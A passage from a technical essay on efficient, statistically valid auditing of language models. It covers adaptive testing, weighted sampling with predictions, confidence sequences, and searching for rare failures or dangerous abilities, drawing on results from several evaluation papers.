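Most of the saving comes from accepting a larger error, not from adapting the test. In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, the adaptive test needed 58 questions on average to reach the target, and randomly chosen questions needed 89. Choosing questions at random would also have skipped 97% of the bank.

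The bank also didn't have hard enough questions for the best models. Its difficulties had a standard deviation of only 0.2, and its hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44, while the best models had abilities above 2. OpenAI's o1 got 90% right on both the full bank and the adaptive test, but well-matched questions would have lowered its adaptive score to about 50%. o1 needed 73 questions, compared with 23 for models close to the average student.

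The adaptive test put all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank, which looks too good. Zheng and colleagues attribute the match to clear gaps between models, but twelve pairs of neighbouring models differed by 0.01 or less on the full bank, and the two tests typically disagreed by 0.15. Each of those pairs was about equally likely to come out in either order, so the chance of matching the full bank on all twelve was below one in a thousand. An auditor shouldn't expect a test of this length to reproduce a ranking that closely.

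Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, had far more models to calibrate on. Their system, ATLAS, uses public results from more than 3,000 models on five benchmarks and holds back a tenth of the models for testing. Each item's curve has a third parameter, the chance that even a very weak model answers the item correctly. To avoid always using the same items, ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative ones. It stops when the standard error falls to the target, but never before 30 items or after 500.

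ATLAS estimates ability, which can differ between models with the same accuracy. Two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, received abilities of 1.2 and 0.6 because one did better on hard items and the other on easy ones. When Li and colleagues ranked models by ability instead of accuracy, between 23% and 31% of them moved by more than ten places. Ability rankings were also more repeatable. Rankings from two random halves of WinoGrande had a correlation of 0.981 for ability and 0.943 for accuracy.

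An auditor who has to report accuracy can convert the estimate to accuracy. ATLAS does this by combining the scores on the items it used with the predicted chances of success on the rest. The table compares ATLAS's average errors, at a target standard error of 0.1, with those from 100 randomly chosen items.

| Benchmark | Items used by ATLAS | Error in ability: ATLAS | Error in ability: 100 random items | Error in accuracy: ATLAS | Error in accuracy: 100 random items |
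|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

ATLAS is as accurate as a random sample of 100 items while using 30% to 59% fewer items. This saving is useful but much smaller than the reduction of up to 90% that Li and colleagues report relative to the whole benchmark.

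Many evaluations grade on a continuous scale instead of pass or fail. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to scores between 0 and 1. They keep the logistic curve for the expected score $\mu$ and assume the scores have variance $k\mu(1-\mu)$, where $k = 1/a^2$ is the same for all items in a dataset. The information is then approximately $\mu(1-\mu)/k$, the same formula as before.

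Their test ranks several models at once. After each answer, it calculates the probability that a model is better than its neighbour in the ranking:

$$P(\theta_i > \theta_j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\hat\theta_i - \hat\theta_j}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_i^2 + \mathrm{SE}_j^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The test stops when it reaches 95% confidence in the order of every neighbouring pair, or when the budget runs out. Until then, it queries a model from one of the unsettled pairs, giving priority to models that are cheap to query and whose ability is still uncertain. It therefore stops querying a model once that model is clearly better or worse than its neighbours.

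Balkır and colleagues tried this on nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, with enough budget for about 20 items per model. The adaptive test used 2% of the items and put about seven in eight pairs of models in the right order (a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.75). Under the same budget, random items gave a $\tau$ of 0.62 and a fixed set of the most discriminating items gave 0.71, so choosing discriminating items accounts for much of the gain. The adaptive test left 51% of pairs too close to call, compared with 26% on the full data, and ordered 99% of the others correctly.

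The 2% doesn't include calibration, for which 17 models answered every item at four settings each. Balkır and colleagues estimate that the savings from adaptive testing cover the cost of calibration only after about 70 further evaluations on the same dataset. An auditor with a new set of exploits and one model to test would therefore lose money by calibrating her own adaptive test.

### Why a small standard error is not a guarantee

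An auditor might report $\hat\theta \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$ as a 95% interval. Even if the item curves are right, this interval, like an ordinary one, has close to 95% coverage if she stops at a small target standard error, but not if she stops when it lies entirely on one side of a threshold. The ranking test of Balkır and colleagues has this problem because it checks its 95% confidence after every answer. They acknowledge that, with five models, the chance of at least one wrong order can reach 18%, and that figure does not account for the repeated checks.

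The standard error can also be too small early in a test, because the program calculates it at the estimated ability rather than the true one. Suppose a model's true ability is 0, but some lucky answers have raised the estimate to 1. The program then sends items of difficulty 1 and counts 0.56 of information for each (with $a = 1.5$), but at the true ability each item provides only 0.34.

The betting method can fix both problems if the curves are right. For any candidate ability $\theta_0$, the curves give the probability of each answer, so the evaluator can bet against $\theta_0$ at fair odds even though she chooses each item after seeing the earlier answers. If she spreads her bets according to her prior, her wealth against $\theta_0$ is the prior density at $\theta_0$ divided by the posterior density. She excludes $\theta_0$ once the posterior density there falls to a twentieth of the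 prior density. With a standard normal prior and a posterior standard deviation of 0.3, the interval for a model of average ability is about ±0.91 instead of ±0.59. Narrowing it to ±0.59 would take about 2.7 times as many items.

The odds are fair only if the item curves describe the model she is testing, and changing the interval can't correct for curves that don't. Li and colleagues provide some evidence of how large the errors can be. A standard error of 0.1 implies an average error of about 0.08. They found an average error of 0.064 on TruthfulQA, but almost twice the implied value on WinoGrande and HellaSwag. The calibration had passed the usual checks of statistical fit on all three benchmarks.

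One possible cause is that an adaptive test favours items with high estimated discrimination, and some of those estimates are high only by luck. If 20 items have an estimated $a$ of 1.5 but a true $a$ of 1.2, the test will stop at a reported standard error of 0.30 when the true one is at least 0.37.

**Calibration on older models.** Li and colleagues calibrated items from ARC, a set of science questions, on models released before May 2024 and then tested later models. With the target standard error still at 0.1, the average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. The error in accuracy rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. The standard error used in the stopping rule doesn't reflect this increase, because it is calculated from the old curves. If those curves make every item look harder than it is for new models, more items would not help, since the standard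 error would keep shrinking while the ability estimate settled on the wrong value.

These later models still came from the same public leaderboard, and a much stronger model could be beyond the items' difficulty range. On the medical bank, a model with an ability of 4 would answer 98% of typical questions correctly. Its ability estimate would need more than 500 of these questions to reach the standard error that average models' estimates reached with 23.

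But calibration can transfer well to unfamiliar models. Balkır and colleagues calibrated on models from three companies and ranked models from three others. The adaptive test's average $\tau$ was 0.76, about the same as before. The average for the fixed set of discriminating items fell to 0.63, and that set ranked the new models in roughly reverse order on TruthfulQA.

**Leaked items.** An adaptive test can magnify the effect of items the model saw in training. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to a fifth of the items, spread evenly over all difficulties, and the calibration models have not. The test keeps raising the difficulty until the model gets about half the items right. With $a = 1.5$, the estimate settles about 0.34 too high, which is more than the reported standard error of 0.3. If the model has memorized half the items, it gets at least half right at any difficulty, so the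 estimate rises to the top of the bank's difficulty range. A random test of the same model would show 75% accuracy instead of 50%. That error is also large, but it is bounded.

Adaptive tests also reuse their most informative items, so a developer can guess which ones to train on. Drawing from the top five, as ATLAS does, makes this harder: no more than 12% of its tests, on average, used any given item. (A later section covers models and providers that respond to the audit.)

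A single ability estimate can mislead when a model is better at some kinds of task than others. Suppose the model is good at exploiting memory errors, with an ability of 1, and bad at exploiting web applications, with an ability of −1. On programs of average difficulty with $a = 1.5$, it succeeds 82% of the time on memory errors and 18% of the time on web applications. If the test contains equal numbers of each, the estimate will settle near 0 with a small standard error, but it will be far off for both kinds. A different mix of programs would give a different estimate. Zheng and colleagues checked that a single ability explained most of the variation among medical students, but language models may fail in other patterns. They warn that a model can answer complex questions and still miss basic facts that matter for safety, and they suggest a compulsory set of safety questions that every model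 must pass.

A well-matched adaptive test is also poor at revealing that the curves are wrong. When the predicted chance of success is 50%, neither a success nor a failure is surprising, so any single item gives the auditor little warning. A failure on a very easy program or a success on a very hard one would be stronger evidence of an error, but the test avoids programs at those extremes.

She can get that warning by setting aside part of her budget for items drawn at random from the whole bank. If the curves and the estimated ability predict 70% success on 50 such items and the model answers only 50% correctly, the gap is about three standard errors, and she should not trust the ability estimate. Those 50 answers also give her an accuracy estimate that doesn't depend on the curves.

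## Choosing items with predictions while keeping the score unbiased

The ability estimate from an adaptive test can be very inaccurate if the item curves are wrong. But an auditor who wants to estimate mean accuracy can use predictions to choose which items to query without biasing the estimate, no matter how bad the predictions are.

### Correcting for uneven selection

Suppose the evaluator has a predicted success chance $\hat p_i$ for each of the $N$ programs in her pool, perhaps from the results of earlier models. She picks a program $I$ at random, with a probability $q_I$ that can be higher for some programs than for others, and gets a score $x$ of 1 or 0. That one query gives her the estimate

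$$\phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i + \frac{x-\hat p_I}{N q_I}$$

The first term is the predicted mean over the pool. The second term corrects that mean using the prediction error on the chosen program, divided by the pool size and by that program's selection probability. Survey statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. If she is half as likely to pick one program as another, its error counts twice as much when she picks it.

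To see that the estimate is unbiased, let $p_i$ be the model's true success chance on program $i$. She picks that program with probability $q_i$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \hat p_i + \sum_i q_i\,\frac{p_i-\hat p_i}{N q_i}$$
$$= \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \hat p_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\hat p_i) = \theta$$

The selection probabilities cancel first, then the predictions. The proof requires that every program have some chance of selection and that she set the predictions and probabilities before she sees the answer. She may change both between queries. Her estimate after $n$ queries is the average of the $n$ values of $\phi$.

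In an example pool of four programs, the model can crack three. The predicted mean is 55%, which is 20 points below the true rate of 75%.

| Program | Predicted chance | Selection probability | Score | Estimate if she picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 + 0.1/0.4 = 80.0% |
| B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.55 + 0.3/1.6 = 73.8% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.55 + 0.5/1.6 = 86.3% |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.55 − 0.1/0.4 = 30.0% |

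The four estimates, weighted by their selection probabilities, average exactly 75%. Simply averaging the scores would have given her 90% in the long run, because she rarely picks the program the model fails on.

The estimates also vary less than the raw scores. An estimate from one query has a standard deviation of 16 points here, compared with 22 points using the same predictions but equal selection probabilities, and 43 points for the raw score of a randomly chosen program.

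### What uneven selection gains and costs

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) prove in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* that if the predictions are correct, the best selection probabilities are proportional to $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$. The same rule applies to dividing repeat tries among the items of a fixed pool.

This rule often reduces variance only slightly compared with uniform selection. On Miller's even spread of difficulty, a plain score has a variance of 0.250 per query. Correct predictions with uniform selection reduce it to 0.167, and adding the best selection probabilities reduces it to 0.154. The rule helps more when a few items are uncertain and the model is almost sure to pass or fail the rest. If the model has a success chance of 1% or 99% on nine items in ten and 50% on the tenth, the best selection probabilities give 43% less variance than uniform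 selection.

The estimate can be unreliable when an item has a very small selection probability. Suppose the evaluator is so sure the model will fail on program D that she gives it a 1% chance of selection, but the model can crack it. A query that picks D then gives an estimate of $0.55 + 0.9/0.04$, or 2,305%. The other 99% of queries give estimates that average 78%. The method is still unbiased because all the queries together average 100%, which is now the true accuracy. But an audit of 50 queries would probably never pick D, and would then report a rate far too low.

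Betting makes this worse, because the bettor has to be able to pay for the most extreme result that could occur. Her wealth against a candidate accuracy $m$ changes by the factor $1+\lambda(\phi-m)$, which must never be negative. If $h$ is the smallest selection probability, Hsu and Shekhar show that she has to keep her bet within

$$-\frac{1}{1-m+\frac{1}{Nh}} \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \frac{1}{m+\frac{1}{Nh}}$$

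With uniform selection, $Nh = 1$, and she can bet up to 0.67 against a candidate of 50%. If the least likely item has a twentieth of the uniform probability, she can bet only up to 0.049.

Suppose the true accuracy is 55% and the variance of $\phi$ is 1/6. The best bet against 50% is then about 0.3, and her wealth reaches 20 after roughly 400 queries. If her bet is limited to 0.049, she needs about 1,300. If she instead gives every item at least 40% of the uniform probability, she can bet up to 0.33, so the limit doesn't slow her down. The limit also matters less in long, precise audits, because the best bet against a candidate only one percentage point from the truth is about 0.06.

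### Predictions from earlier models

Wu and colleagues predict a new model's success on each question from earlier models' results on the same questions. They describe each model by a list of 8 to 64 abilities and each question by a corresponding list of demands, and base the prediction on how well the two lists match. The curves in the last section did the same with a single ability. The program starts by assigning the new model the average abilities of the earlier ones, then updates them after every answer. Early on, it favours questions that would most improve its predictions. Later, it favours those with the least predictable answers. It always spreads at least 5% of the selection probability evenly over the pool.

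After a fixed number of queries, the auditor reports the average of $\phi$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This interval's coverage is approximate and requires a large sample, but not good predictions. It holds only at the planned number of queries. An exact interval is much harder to get. The simplest one, which allows for the largest possible correction at every query, would have a half-width of 157 percentage points after 1,200 queries.

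Wu and colleagues tested the method on public leaderboard records for about 4,400 models. They fitted the predictions on the older half and audited the newer half, using budgets between 2.5% and 25% of each question pool. With complete records, the intervals were as narrow as those from uniform sampling with four to five times as many queries. Coverage was close to 95% and showed no trend with release date, although the question data came only from older models.

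The factor of five is partly due to a weak baseline. The uniform baseline picks each question independently with the same probability and divides the number of correct answers by the planned number of queries. The actual number of queries varies from run to run, which adds noise. By the paper's formula, this baseline's variance is proportional to $\theta$, while that of an ordinary success rate is proportional to $\theta(1-\theta)$. For a model with 50% accuracy, a fivefold gain over the baseline is therefore about a 2.5-fold gain over the ordinary success rate. That is close to the 1.8- to 2.4-fold gain that Wu and colleagues report over the strongest of their other baselines, which they chose after seeing the results to favour the baselines.

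Even a twofold saving in queries is valuable to an organisation that tests hundreds of models on the same questions, though it is less relevant to someone with a new test. When Wu and colleagues kept only 0.1% of the records, the method retained a small advantage at most budgets but lost it at the two largest. They also tried the method on GPQA without any earlier GPQA results, using data from similarly worded questions in another test, MMLU-Pro. The gain over uniform sampling was at most 32%. Tuning the method takes further queries to other models, which the reported budgets don't include.

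### Drawing each item only once

The method of Wu and colleagues can pick the same question twice, which wastes a query if the model would give the same answer. Removing each question after it is used prevents this, but the selection probabilities of the remaining questions must then be larger to add up to 1. Dividing by the old probabilities gives the wrong correction, and when Wu and colleagues did this, coverage fell substantially at moderate and large budgets.

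*CELEUS* (2026) gives a version that works. It replaces predictions with actual scores as they come in, and uses the selection probabilities among the items that are left:

$$\hat S_t = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i\ \text{used}} x_i + \sum_{i\ \text{left}} \hat p_i\right) + \frac{x_I-\hat p_I}{N q_I}$$

The same cancellation as before shows that $\hat S_t$ is unbiased for the model's score on the whole pool, given everything seen so far, so betting on $\hat S_t$ gives a confidence sequence. Each remaining item's selection probability is at least 40% of what it would be under uniform sampling.

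*Surrogate scores* replace the predictions $\hat p_i$. In the main experiments, they come from the probabilities the audited model assigns to the possible answers. A smaller model with 7 or 8 billion parameters answers the same questions, and the method favours those on which the audited model is confident but the smaller model disagrees. If these signals are misleading, the audit takes longer, but its coverage doesn't fall.

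The table shows the median number of labelled items needed for a 95% interval with a total width of 5 points. The standard method (EVALUE in the paper) combines ordinary betting with uniform sampling.

| Test | Items in pool | Standard method | *CELEUS* without surrogates, uniform selection | *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
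| AG News (topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method used 54% to 62% fewer labels than the standard one. The middle version, which makes no predictions and selects items uniformly, already used 37% to 46% fewer, so most of the saving doesn't come from predictions. Drawing without replacement can't explain the middle version's saving, because it sampled less than 7% of each pool. That saving must come from other differences in how the middle version and the standard method build their intervals. Surrogate scores and uneven selection together reduced the number of labels by a further 18% on SST-2, 37% on MMLU and 30% on AG News.

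### Cer-Eval and groups chosen from the data

Cer-Eval, an earlier method by Wang and co-authors, saves queries by dividing the pool into groups. According to *CELEUS*, Cer-Eval's guarantee covers groups fixed in advance, but the practical algorithm learns the groups from the scores and keeps updating them. This can make the interval too narrow. If the algorithm groups a few items because they happened to get the same score, the group will look more uniform than it is.

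In simulations that stopped at a total width of 5 points, Cer-Eval's intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time instead of 5%, while the betting methods missed it 2% to 3% of the time. The simulations used artificial data chosen to expose the problem, so 16.1% isn't an estimate of the error rate on real benchmarks. The paper leaves open whether a better proof or a modified algorithm could make learned groups valid. On MMLU, *CELEUS*, which is valid, needed 16% to 37% fewer labels than Cer-Eval, depending on the pair of models.

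### Why uniform selection is hard to beat

Hsu and Shekhar combine predictions from earlier models with confidence sequences, and compare two ways of building the sequence. One bets on $\phi$ as described above. The other, reverse information projection, finds the set of success chances closest to the predictions that would average to the candidate accuracy. It then bets according to how much more likely each answer is under the predictions than under that set. When the true success chances are known, no other valid bet makes wealth grow faster on average than this one for a given selection rule.

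Experiments on simulated pools then compared several selection rules. One rule chose questions to make wealth grow as fast as possible against both ends of the current interval, and others mixed that rule with uniform selection and with questions that would improve the predictions. No rule was best in every scenario, but betting on $\phi$ with uniform selection was always competitive. In one experiment with 500 questions, the growth rule combined with betting on $\phi$ did much worse than uniform selection, even though it was given the true success probabilities.

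That last result can't come from bad predictions, so the likely cause is uneven selection. The growth rule gives some questions a very small probability of being selected, and the limit on bets then slows the whole procedure. Reverse information projection has no such limit because it doesn't divide by the selection probability. It did better in most of the experiments with known success chances.

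Prediction errors affect both methods once the true chances are unknown. They only add noise to betting on $\phi$, since $\phi$ stays unbiased. They do more harm to reverse information projection, which uses the predictions to set the odds, so wrong predictions directly reduce the growth of wealth. Audits with both methods took longer when the new model was unlike the earlier ones. Hsu and Shekhar derive bounds on the width that include both effects, but describe the bounds as loose and the paper as preliminary.

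Good predictions also help more than clever selection. *CELEUS* varied the two separately in an experiment with partly simulated data. On SST-2, accurate surrogate scores with uniform selection needed 2,718 labels, while poor surrogate scores needed 8,060, even when the selection rule used the true size of every error. On MMLU, the figures were 1,678 and 2,434.

This helps reconcile the results with the large gains that Wu and colleagues found. They had real records from more than 2,000 models, and the width of their approximate interval depends on the typical size of the corrections, not the largest possible size. Their own experiments also support even selection at larger budgets. They gave the same predictions to an older method by Zrnic and Candès, which goes through the questions in a fixed order and decides at random whether to query each one. When the budget exceeded roughly 10% of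 the pool, the older method gave narrower intervals than theirs, and its best setting was close to uniform selection. An auditor who wants to stop early should therefore use predictions in the estimate and keep the selection probabilities fairly even.

### Labels and queries

*CELEUS* counts labels, meaning the correct answers or human judgments needed to score the model's outputs. It runs the audited model on the entire pool before selecting the first item, because the surrogate scores and the selection rule depend on the outputs. On SST-2, this takes 68,221 queries, compared with 6,889 for the standard method. An auditor who pays by the query would therefore pay about ten times as much to save 3,733 labels.

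The paper gives a formula for when this is worthwhile. If computing time and the smaller model are free, a label has to cost at least 12 to 22 times as much as a query, depending on the test. For this to be worthwhile compared with the version without surrogates, which needs no outputs in advance, a label has to cost 49 to 94 times as much as a query.

That might be true when doctors have to grade long medical answers. It isn't true of the exploit audit, where an attempt costs $200 and a script can check whether the exploit works. Once the evaluator had paid for all 400 attempts, she would score them all. The methods from Wu and colleagues and from Hsu and Shekhar do save queries, because their predictions come from earlier models. *CELEUS* could also save queries if its selection rule and surrogate scores didn't use the audited model's outputs, but the paper didn't test such a version.

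### From the pool to the population

All three methods first estimate accuracy on the pool. Wu and colleagues stop there, because benchmark designers often include unusual or adversarial questions and the pool may not represent any wider population. *CELEUS* goes on to population accuracy, on the assumption that the pool is a random sample. For scores between 0 and 1, it widens the interval on each side by

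$$\Delta_N = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha_2)}{2N}}$$

where $\alpha_2$ is the error allowed for this step. In the experiments, half of the 5% error allowance goes to the pool estimate and half to the correction.

The correction depends on the size of the pool, not on the number of queries. It is 0.6 points for the 68,221 items of SST-2 but 7.4 points for a pool of 400 programs. Even if the evaluator queried all 400 programs, her interval for population accuracy would be ±7.4 points. An interval 5 points wide (±2.5) requires a pool of at least about 3,500 items.

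With a small pool, she does about as well without predictions. If the 400 programs are a random sample from the population and she queries them in random order, each answer is a random draw from the population. The normal mixture from earlier then gives an interval of ±7.6 points after 400 queries without any correction, and she can narrow it further by adding new programs.

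## Searching for rare abilities and failures

The last section estimated only averages, which are of little use for finding out whether a model can ever do something or where it fails badly. A model that answers 99.9% of requests safely has almost the same average as one that answers 99.99% safely, but over a million requests the first gives about 1,000 unsafe answers and the second about 100. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that when a model is used at large scale, unlikely events can become certain to happen eventually. An average can also hide a weak spot. A system for reading clinical notes, described below, agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time on its worst category.

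### When every attempt fails

Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether the model can break into a hardened system, and every attempt fails. If its success chance is $p$, then $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. She can exclude $p$ at the 95% level once this probability is at most 5%, which takes

$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)}$$

failures in a row.

| Success chance to exclude | Failures in a row | Cost at $200 an attempt |
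|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | $5,800 |
| 5% or more | 59 | $11,800 |
| 1% or more | 299 | $59,800 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | $599,000 |

If all $n$ attempts fail, the upper limit on the success rate is about $3/n$. Doctors call this the rule of three, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes its use for complications that have not yet occurred. According to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), engineers call the same method zero-failure testing because the unwanted event in their case is a failure.

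Even a model whose success rate is below the limit will often fail the test. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a model with a 0.5% chance of success on each attempt, half the limit, would fail 299 times in a row only about 22% of the time.

The evaluator can get the same number by betting against the hypothesis that the success chance is at least 1%. She stakes her entire wealth on failure at every attempt. At fair odds, each failure multiplies her wealth by 1/0.99, so it reaches 20 at the 299th failure. The bet is therefore anytime-valid and needs no more queries than the fixed-sample test. In earlier sections, validity at every query always required extra queries, but here it doesn't because a success can't be undone. For any true rate, there is a first query at which her upper limit drops below that rate, and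 she makes an error only if she has seen no success by then. Checking again after later queries doesn't add to her chance of error. *CITE* (2026) uses this argument to bound the chances of many unseen answers at once.

The drawback is that the first success takes all her wealth, so she can never reject afterwards. A more cautious bet leaves her some wealth after a success. If she bets as though the true rate were 0.2%, she needs 373 failures instead of 299, plus about 200 more for each success. The evenly spread bets from the section on confidence sequences would need 984 failures, because they also put money on success rates irrelevant to this question.

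She could instead plan for 473 attempts and allow one success, which also has a 5% error rate. But she can't plan for 299 and then extend the audit to 473 if she sees one success, because that raises the chance of wrongly excluding a true rate of 1% to 7.6%.

### Two opposed hypotheses

These bounds apply to attempts drawn at random. An auditor looking for a weakness instead picks the inputs that look most suspicious, and adjusts her choices as answers come in. Zhou and colleagues propose two hypotheses that she can still test. Both concern subgroups, which are sets of inputs that make up at least a share $\varepsilon$ of normal use (5% in their experiments). A subgroup $S$ is a failure mode if the model's mean score $V(S)$ on it is below a threshold $q$.

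Under the *model's hypothesis*, there are no failure modes:

$$V(S) \ge q \quad \text{for every } S \text{ with share at least } \varepsilon$$

The *auditor's hypothesis* is that there is some query $\tau \le m$, where $m$ is her query budget, from which every subgroup $S_t$ she picks has $V(S_t) < q$.

The auditor can reject the hypothesis about the model at any time. Before each query, she picks a subgroup, draws a random input from it, and bets that the model will answer incorrectly. If the hypothesis is true, every subgroup she could pick has a mean score of at least $q$, so each bet is fair at best, however she chose the subgroup. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

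Rejecting the auditor's hypothesis means passing the model, and no valid test can usefully do this before query $m$. Consider one search that finds no failure mode, and a second that makes the same choices up to query $m-1$ but then finds a failure mode and stays on it. The answers before query $m$ look the same in both searches, so a test will pass the model early equally often in both, and in the second search this is an error. A test with a 5% error rate can therefore pass the model before query $m$ at most 5% of the time, even if the model has no failure modes.

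From query $m$ onwards, she bets that the model will answer correctly more often than $q$. With a threshold of $q = 85\%$, she needs at least 19 correct answers in a row, because a model with 85% accuracy has more than a 5% chance of getting 18 in a row. With $m = 40$, the model can pass at query 58 at the earliest.

She can run both tests at the 5% level without a correction because the two hypotheses can't both be true. Both can be false, however, if the model has a failure mode that her search keeps missing. A pass is then formally correct but gives no information about the failure mode. It shows only that at least one of the subgroups she picked from query $m$ onwards met the threshold.

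A pass supports a claim of general robustness only if the search is *consistent*, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the subgroups the search picks end up below the threshold. Zhou and colleagues prove that with such a search the two hypotheses become exact opposites as $m$ grows without limit. Random sampling combined with a good enough statistical model of the scores is consistent. At $m = 40$ the proof gives little assurance, because 40 random queries include on average only two inputs from a failure mode that makes up 5% of use, and have a 13% chance of including none.

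The hypothesis that a model has no failure mode is more demanding than it looks, because any set of inputs counts as a subgroup. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same input and is wrong on 1% of inputs. Those inputs, together with enough others to make up 5% of use, form a subgroup with 80% accuracy. With a threshold of 85%, the model has a failure mode even though it is 99% accurate overall. An auditor who rejects the hypothesis still has to find out whether the failures share a recognizable theme.

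### Betting while the search is still learning

The simplest test uses the likelihood ratio between a fixed lower accuracy and $q$. If that accuracy is 70% and $q$ is 85%, each wrong answer doubles the auditor's wealth and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.82. A second version replaces the fixed 70% with an estimate updated before every answer, so the size of the bet adjusts to the failure rate she observes.

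Either bet can lose nearly all her wealth while she is still querying subgroups where accuracy is high. If she spends 60 queries on subgroups with 95% accuracy, the 70% bet leaves her with about a ten-thousandth of her starting wealth. If she then finds a subgroup with 60% accuracy, she typically needs another 75 queries for her wealth to reach 20.

Zhou and colleagues therefore add a variant based on the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a classical method for detecting when a process changes. (A later section uses related methods to detect changes in the model itself.) The auditor splits her starting wealth, as in the method of mixtures, but starts betting each portion at a different query. With 100 equal portions, the one that starts at query 61 has lost nothing during the search and can bring her total to 20 by itself in about 47 queries. The portions that start just before and after it shorten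 the wait further.

Even a perfect search needs more queries when the failure is milder. With an accuracy threshold of 85%, the best possible bet needs about 16 queries if the subgroup's accuracy is 60%, 42 if it is 70%, and 330 if it is 80%.

### Altered exam questions and clinical notes

In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated models on the 448 science questions of GPQA. They set a success chance for each combination of subject and education level, and in three versions they lowered it for chemistry, to 25–40%, 50–75% or 60–77%. In a fourth version, every success chance was at or above the 85% threshold. Each audit had $m = 40$ and could use at most 250 queries, and they ran 100 replicates of each setting.

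The adaptive auditor trained small neural networks on the text of the questions to predict where the model would fail, and retrained them after each answer. Other auditors followed a fixed plan, such as sampling evenly from known groups. One auditor, the oracle, was given the failure mode at the start.

| Auditor and test | Result when chemistry was degraded |
|---|---|
| Oracle, fixed likelihood ratio | Best overall; as few as 15 to 25 queries |
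| Adaptive, updated estimate and learning period | Highest detection rate of the adaptive tests |
| Adaptive, updated estimate only | Generally ahead of the fixed likelihood ratio |
| Adaptive, fixed likelihood ratio | Generally lower; the learning period made little difference |
| Plan fixed beforehand | Low detection rate; often passed the faulty model |

The oracle's 15 to 25 queries are about as many as the best possible bet needs for a subgroup with 60% to 65% accuracy. This count includes only the queries needed to prove a known failure, not those needed to find it.

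The last row is the most important for readers of audit reports. The plans had failed to find the failure mode, so those passes were not statistical errors. But a reader who sees only "passed" would wrongly conclude that there was none to find. When the model had no failure mode, the better searches needed more queries to pass it, because they kept finding its relatively weak areas.

No method reported a failure in 100 replicates on the intact model, which by the rule of three puts each method's false-positive rate below about 3% in that setting. According to the appendix, the adaptive auditor chooses the single question with the lowest predicted accuracy, apart from occasional exploration. One question is only 0.2% of the pool, and the hypothesis being tested allows low scores on a group that small, so bets on single questions can be better than fair even when the hypothesis is true. The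 experiment didn't test this risk, because every question had a success chance of at least 85% in the intact model. An auditor who wants the guarantee should draw at random from a subgroup of the required size.

The second experiment used real errors from a language-model system that had extracted 28 kinds of social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. Humans had annotated all 2,268 note-category combinations. The system's agreement with these annotations ranged from 58% to 100% by category, and 11 categories were below the 83% threshold. With $m = 40$, a cap of 400 queries and 40 replicates, the updated estimate with a learning period again had the highest detection rate and needed the fewest queries, except for an auditor told in advance which categories were weak. The adaptive auditor had no access to category labels but still sampled the weak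 categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled.

This is good evidence that the search works when failures are common and follow the wording of the input. But each category makes up only 3.6% of the data, so a failure mode of the required 5% has to combine at least two, which was easy here because so many categories were weak. A system with one weak category among 28 would be a harder test.

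### The chance of a new kind of failure

Developers often fix the failures they find, and then want to know how likely the next user is to meet one nobody has seen. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give an upper limit on this chance that is valid at every query. The developer records whether each test session contained a new kind of failure, and bets that the chance of one is below a candidate value. A single bet would lose too much in the early sessions, which produce many new failures, so the method also starts betting portions of its wealth at different times. The method works because the chance can only fall as the list of known failures grows, provided the system and its users' tasks stay the same.

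They tested the method on 4,961 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. The chance of seeing a new kind of failure began at about 15% and fell slowly. Certifying that it was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. In 97.3% of 1,000 trials, the method's upper limit on this chance stayed above the true value throughout the first 3,000 sessions.

A cheap automatic judge can replace some of the careful labels, but only if the developer runs more sessions. One method of correcting for the judge's mistakes cut the careful labels from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. Another needed 3,297 careful labels and 6,291 sessions, more of both than without the judge. An auditor who pays by the query should usually do without the judge, as with *CELEUS* in the last section.

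All new failures count equally toward the limit, whether they delete a comment or a database. Li, Hays and colleagues point out that no sampling method can bound the expected harm if an event too rare to observe could cause unlimited damage.

### When the event sought is a success

For a dangerous ability, the auditor can swap the roles of success and failure. The hypothesis is then that the model's chance of success is at most some small rate, say 1%, on every sizeable group of tasks. The rest of the argument still applies, but the two verdicts now differ much more in the number of queries they require.

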